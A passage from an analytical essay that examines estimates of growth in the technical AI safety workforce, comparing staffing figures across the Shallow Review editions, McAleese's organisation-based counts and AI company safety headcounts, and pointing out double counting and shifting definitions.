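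A better test would be to run the 2025 searches on the previous year and compare the two sets of results, which is possible because papers and forum posts carry dates. The code for the 2025 review is published, but the review includes no such comparison. Someone would still have to filter both years' results by hand to the same standard, since the software missed things.

Without such a test, old work can look like growth. If an academic group has worked on safety since 2021 and the authors first found it in 2025, it appears in the 2025 list but not in earlier ones.

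### The same groups in 2023 and 2024

Comparing the same groups across editions avoids much of this problem, but only six have a single staffing figure in both Gavin Leech's 2023 list and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. Of those six, only the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment, still has a single figure in 2025.

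| Group or agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EleutherAI interpretability | 12 | 6 | no entry |
| FAR AI | 10 | 25 | no entry |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Byrnes's brain research | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Boundaries between agents and their environment | 1 | 0.5 | no entry |
| Redwood Research's control work | 10 | 9 | 5–50 (all groups) |
| **Total** | **36** | **44.5** | – |
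| **Total without FAR AI** | **26** | **19.5** | – |

The six groups' total rose by 24%, which is close to the authors' figure for the whole field only by coincidence. The change depends on which groups are in the table, and without FAR AI the total fell by 25%. Two of the six groups grew, three shrank and one stayed the same.

Some of the individual changes are doubtful too. EleutherAI's figure for 2024 is six, the same as the number of people named in its entry, so the authors may have counted names that year and used a different method in 2023. One of the six, Alex Mallen, is also named under Redwood's control work. Redwood's figure of 10 in 2023 had a question mark, so the fall to 9 is not evidence of a real decline. The figures for Byrnes and for the learning-theoretic agenda are the most believable because so few people are involved, and those changed by a combined total of one FTE.

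Even with perfect figures, the sample would be a poor guide to the field. The six groups make up about 7% of the 2023 staffing total. Most are small teams whose size is easy to guess, while the large areas, such as evals and most of interpretability, have ranges or open-ended figures in 2024. A matched comparison also leaves out every group that started or closed between editions. It can show that the existing small groups did not all expand, but it can't give a growth rate for the field.

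### Changes in the estimates from 2024 to 2025

For the next interval, the comparison has to use ranges. There are 19 entries that cover roughly the same work in both years and have some kind of estimate in each, leaving out iterative alignment. In 16 of them the new range overlaps or touches the old one, so the staffing may not have changed at all. The other three rose clearly:

- red-teaming, from 10–50 to 100+;
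- Transluce's work on using AI to explain other AI systems, from 6 to 15–30;
- AE Studio's search for neglected alignment ideas, from 1–10 to 15.

The 19 entries account for only about a third of the increase in the staffing total. The rest is the staffing of entries added since the 2024 edition, minus that of entries that disappeared. Some of the new entries cover new work, such as emergent misalignment, and others cover older work under a new heading.

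A higher estimate may also just reflect a longer list of papers. The 2024 entry on sparse autoencoders had 17 outputs and an estimate of 10–50 FTEs. A year later it had 44 outputs and an estimate of 50–100, though its list of critiques included a post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving the method lower priority. Other researchers may have more than replaced that team, or the estimate may have been raised because the search found more papers.

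The estimate for iterative alignment went from about 1,000 FTEs to "1000+" and then to ">500 in some sense". The last change doesn't establish that the number halved, because ">500" has no upper limit and could still mean 1,000 people or more. The 2025 edition also has new entries for work that the same company teams may do, including safeguards, character training and model specifications. The lower figure seems to reflect greater uncertainty about whom to count, and nothing in the entry indicates that companies cut these teams.

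By contrast, the figures for mild optimisation rose. Leech guessed 2 FTEs in 2023, with a question mark. The 2024 edition named three researchers but gave only a question mark for staffing, and the 2025 edition named nobody and gave an estimate of 10–50. The 2025 entry lists a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on a training method called MONA. The estimate may include the people behind that paper, which the edition also lists under DeepMind and under iterative alignment. The agenda added nobody to the 2024 total and up to 50 people to the 2025 total, but there is little evidence that anyone was hired.

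### Where the 20% figure might come from

Arb Research mentions growth of around 20% a year while explaining that the list will one day be too long to make by hand. The methods page of the edition's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, repeats the sentence, but neither gives a source for the figure.

The figure of 20% annual growth can't come from the reviews' own numbers. The middle staffing estimates rose by about 55% between the first and second editions and by almost 120% between the second and third. Links rose by 50% and then by about 170%, while the number of agendas outside the labs fell slightly and then rose by about 60%. If the field had grown by 20% a year from 500 FTEs in 2023, it would have had 720 in 2025, less than half the middle estimate for that year. So the authors apparently don't treat their own totals as a measure of growth.

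The closest match is a separate count by Stephen McAleese, a co-author of both the 2024 and 2025 reviews. In September 2025, three months before the latest review, he estimated that the technical safety workforce was growing by 21% a year. The 20% probably comes from this estimate, though the review does not mention it. If so, the two figures are one estimate, so their agreement is not extra evidence of the growth rate.

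### McAleese's count by organisation

McAleese counts by employer instead of by agenda. He lists organisations that work on technical AI safety, with each one's founding year, closing year if any, and estimated number of technical safety staff. For the 2025 count, he used an AI research tool to find organisations and then visited their websites to make the estimates. In principle, this method counts each person once, however many agendas they work on.

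In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 technical FTEs. His 2025 list has 620 at 68 active organisations, a little over a third of the middle estimate in that year's shallow review. Much of the gap probably comes from the double counting in the review and from researchers whose employers are not on his list. His figures for the big companies are also low: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

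McAleese's estimate rose from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 620 in 2025, or about 27% a year, but the 2025 list includes older organisations that he had missed in 2022. Sorting the 2025 list by founding year gives about 400 FTEs for 2022, which implies growth of about 15% a year since then. His growth rate of 21% comes from fitting an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025.

Every rate from the newer list relies on a single staffing figure per organisation, which McAleese applies to every year since the organisation was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010 onwards. A reader noticed that the total for 2016 had gone from under 50 in the old count to over 100 in the new one. The method picks up new organisations but misses hiring at existing ones, so 15% is probably too low for recent years. However, organisations founded since the start of 2023 have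 about 240 of the 620 FTEs, and a comparison of the same groups over time would miss all of them.

The list also has at least one clear error. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and the total includes both.

Readers mainly objected that McAleese counts too few people. One, who works on technical safety at a university, said that many researchers do such work at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. The reader also thought some people on the list did not work on safety, but expected that the count missed more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organisations and using that number as a proxy for the whole field.

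An undercount would not affect the growth rate if the missing share stayed constant, but it may not have. In an earlier forum comment under *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the organisations he tracks. He also gave a growth rate of 28%, from his 2022 model. His later rate is lower even though his later count is much higher, probably in part because he found older organisations and added them to the earlier years, which makes the curve less steep. The shallow reviews don't correct their earlier editions in this way, so such discoveries make their growth look faster.

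Broader definitions give much larger numbers. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those at companies and universities. That estimate covers more than technical research, so the difference between it and McAleese's 620 does not show how many technical researchers he missed.

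### Safety staff as a share of the companies

The 2025 edition gives upper limits for the share of each large AI company's staff who work in safety teams:

| Company | Safety staff as a share of all staff |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% |
| OpenAI | under 3% |
| Meta | under 2% |
| xAI | under 1% |

Earlier editions don't give the share of each company's employees who work on safety, so these figures can't show a trend. Even with a second year of data, the share would be a poor measure of growth in safety teams. If a company grew from 1,000 to 4,000 employees and its safety team grew from 50 to 120, the share would fall from 5% to 3% even though the team had more than doubled. The figures are also upper limits, so they don't show how far below the limit each company's actual share is.

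A newer headcount covers only AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated the companies' safety staff and concluded that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. They reportedly made up 3.4% of the companies' staff, with about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That is similar to the limits in the 2025 edition, but it is unclear which jobs counted as safety.

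Headcounts vary greatly with the definition used. For OpenAI alone, the 2024 edition gave 80 people on a broad definition, McAleese gave 15 in 2025, and the 2026 tally gave about 200. OpenAI may well have hired more safety staff over that period, but these figures, read as a trend, would show a sharp fall followed by a thirteenfold rise.
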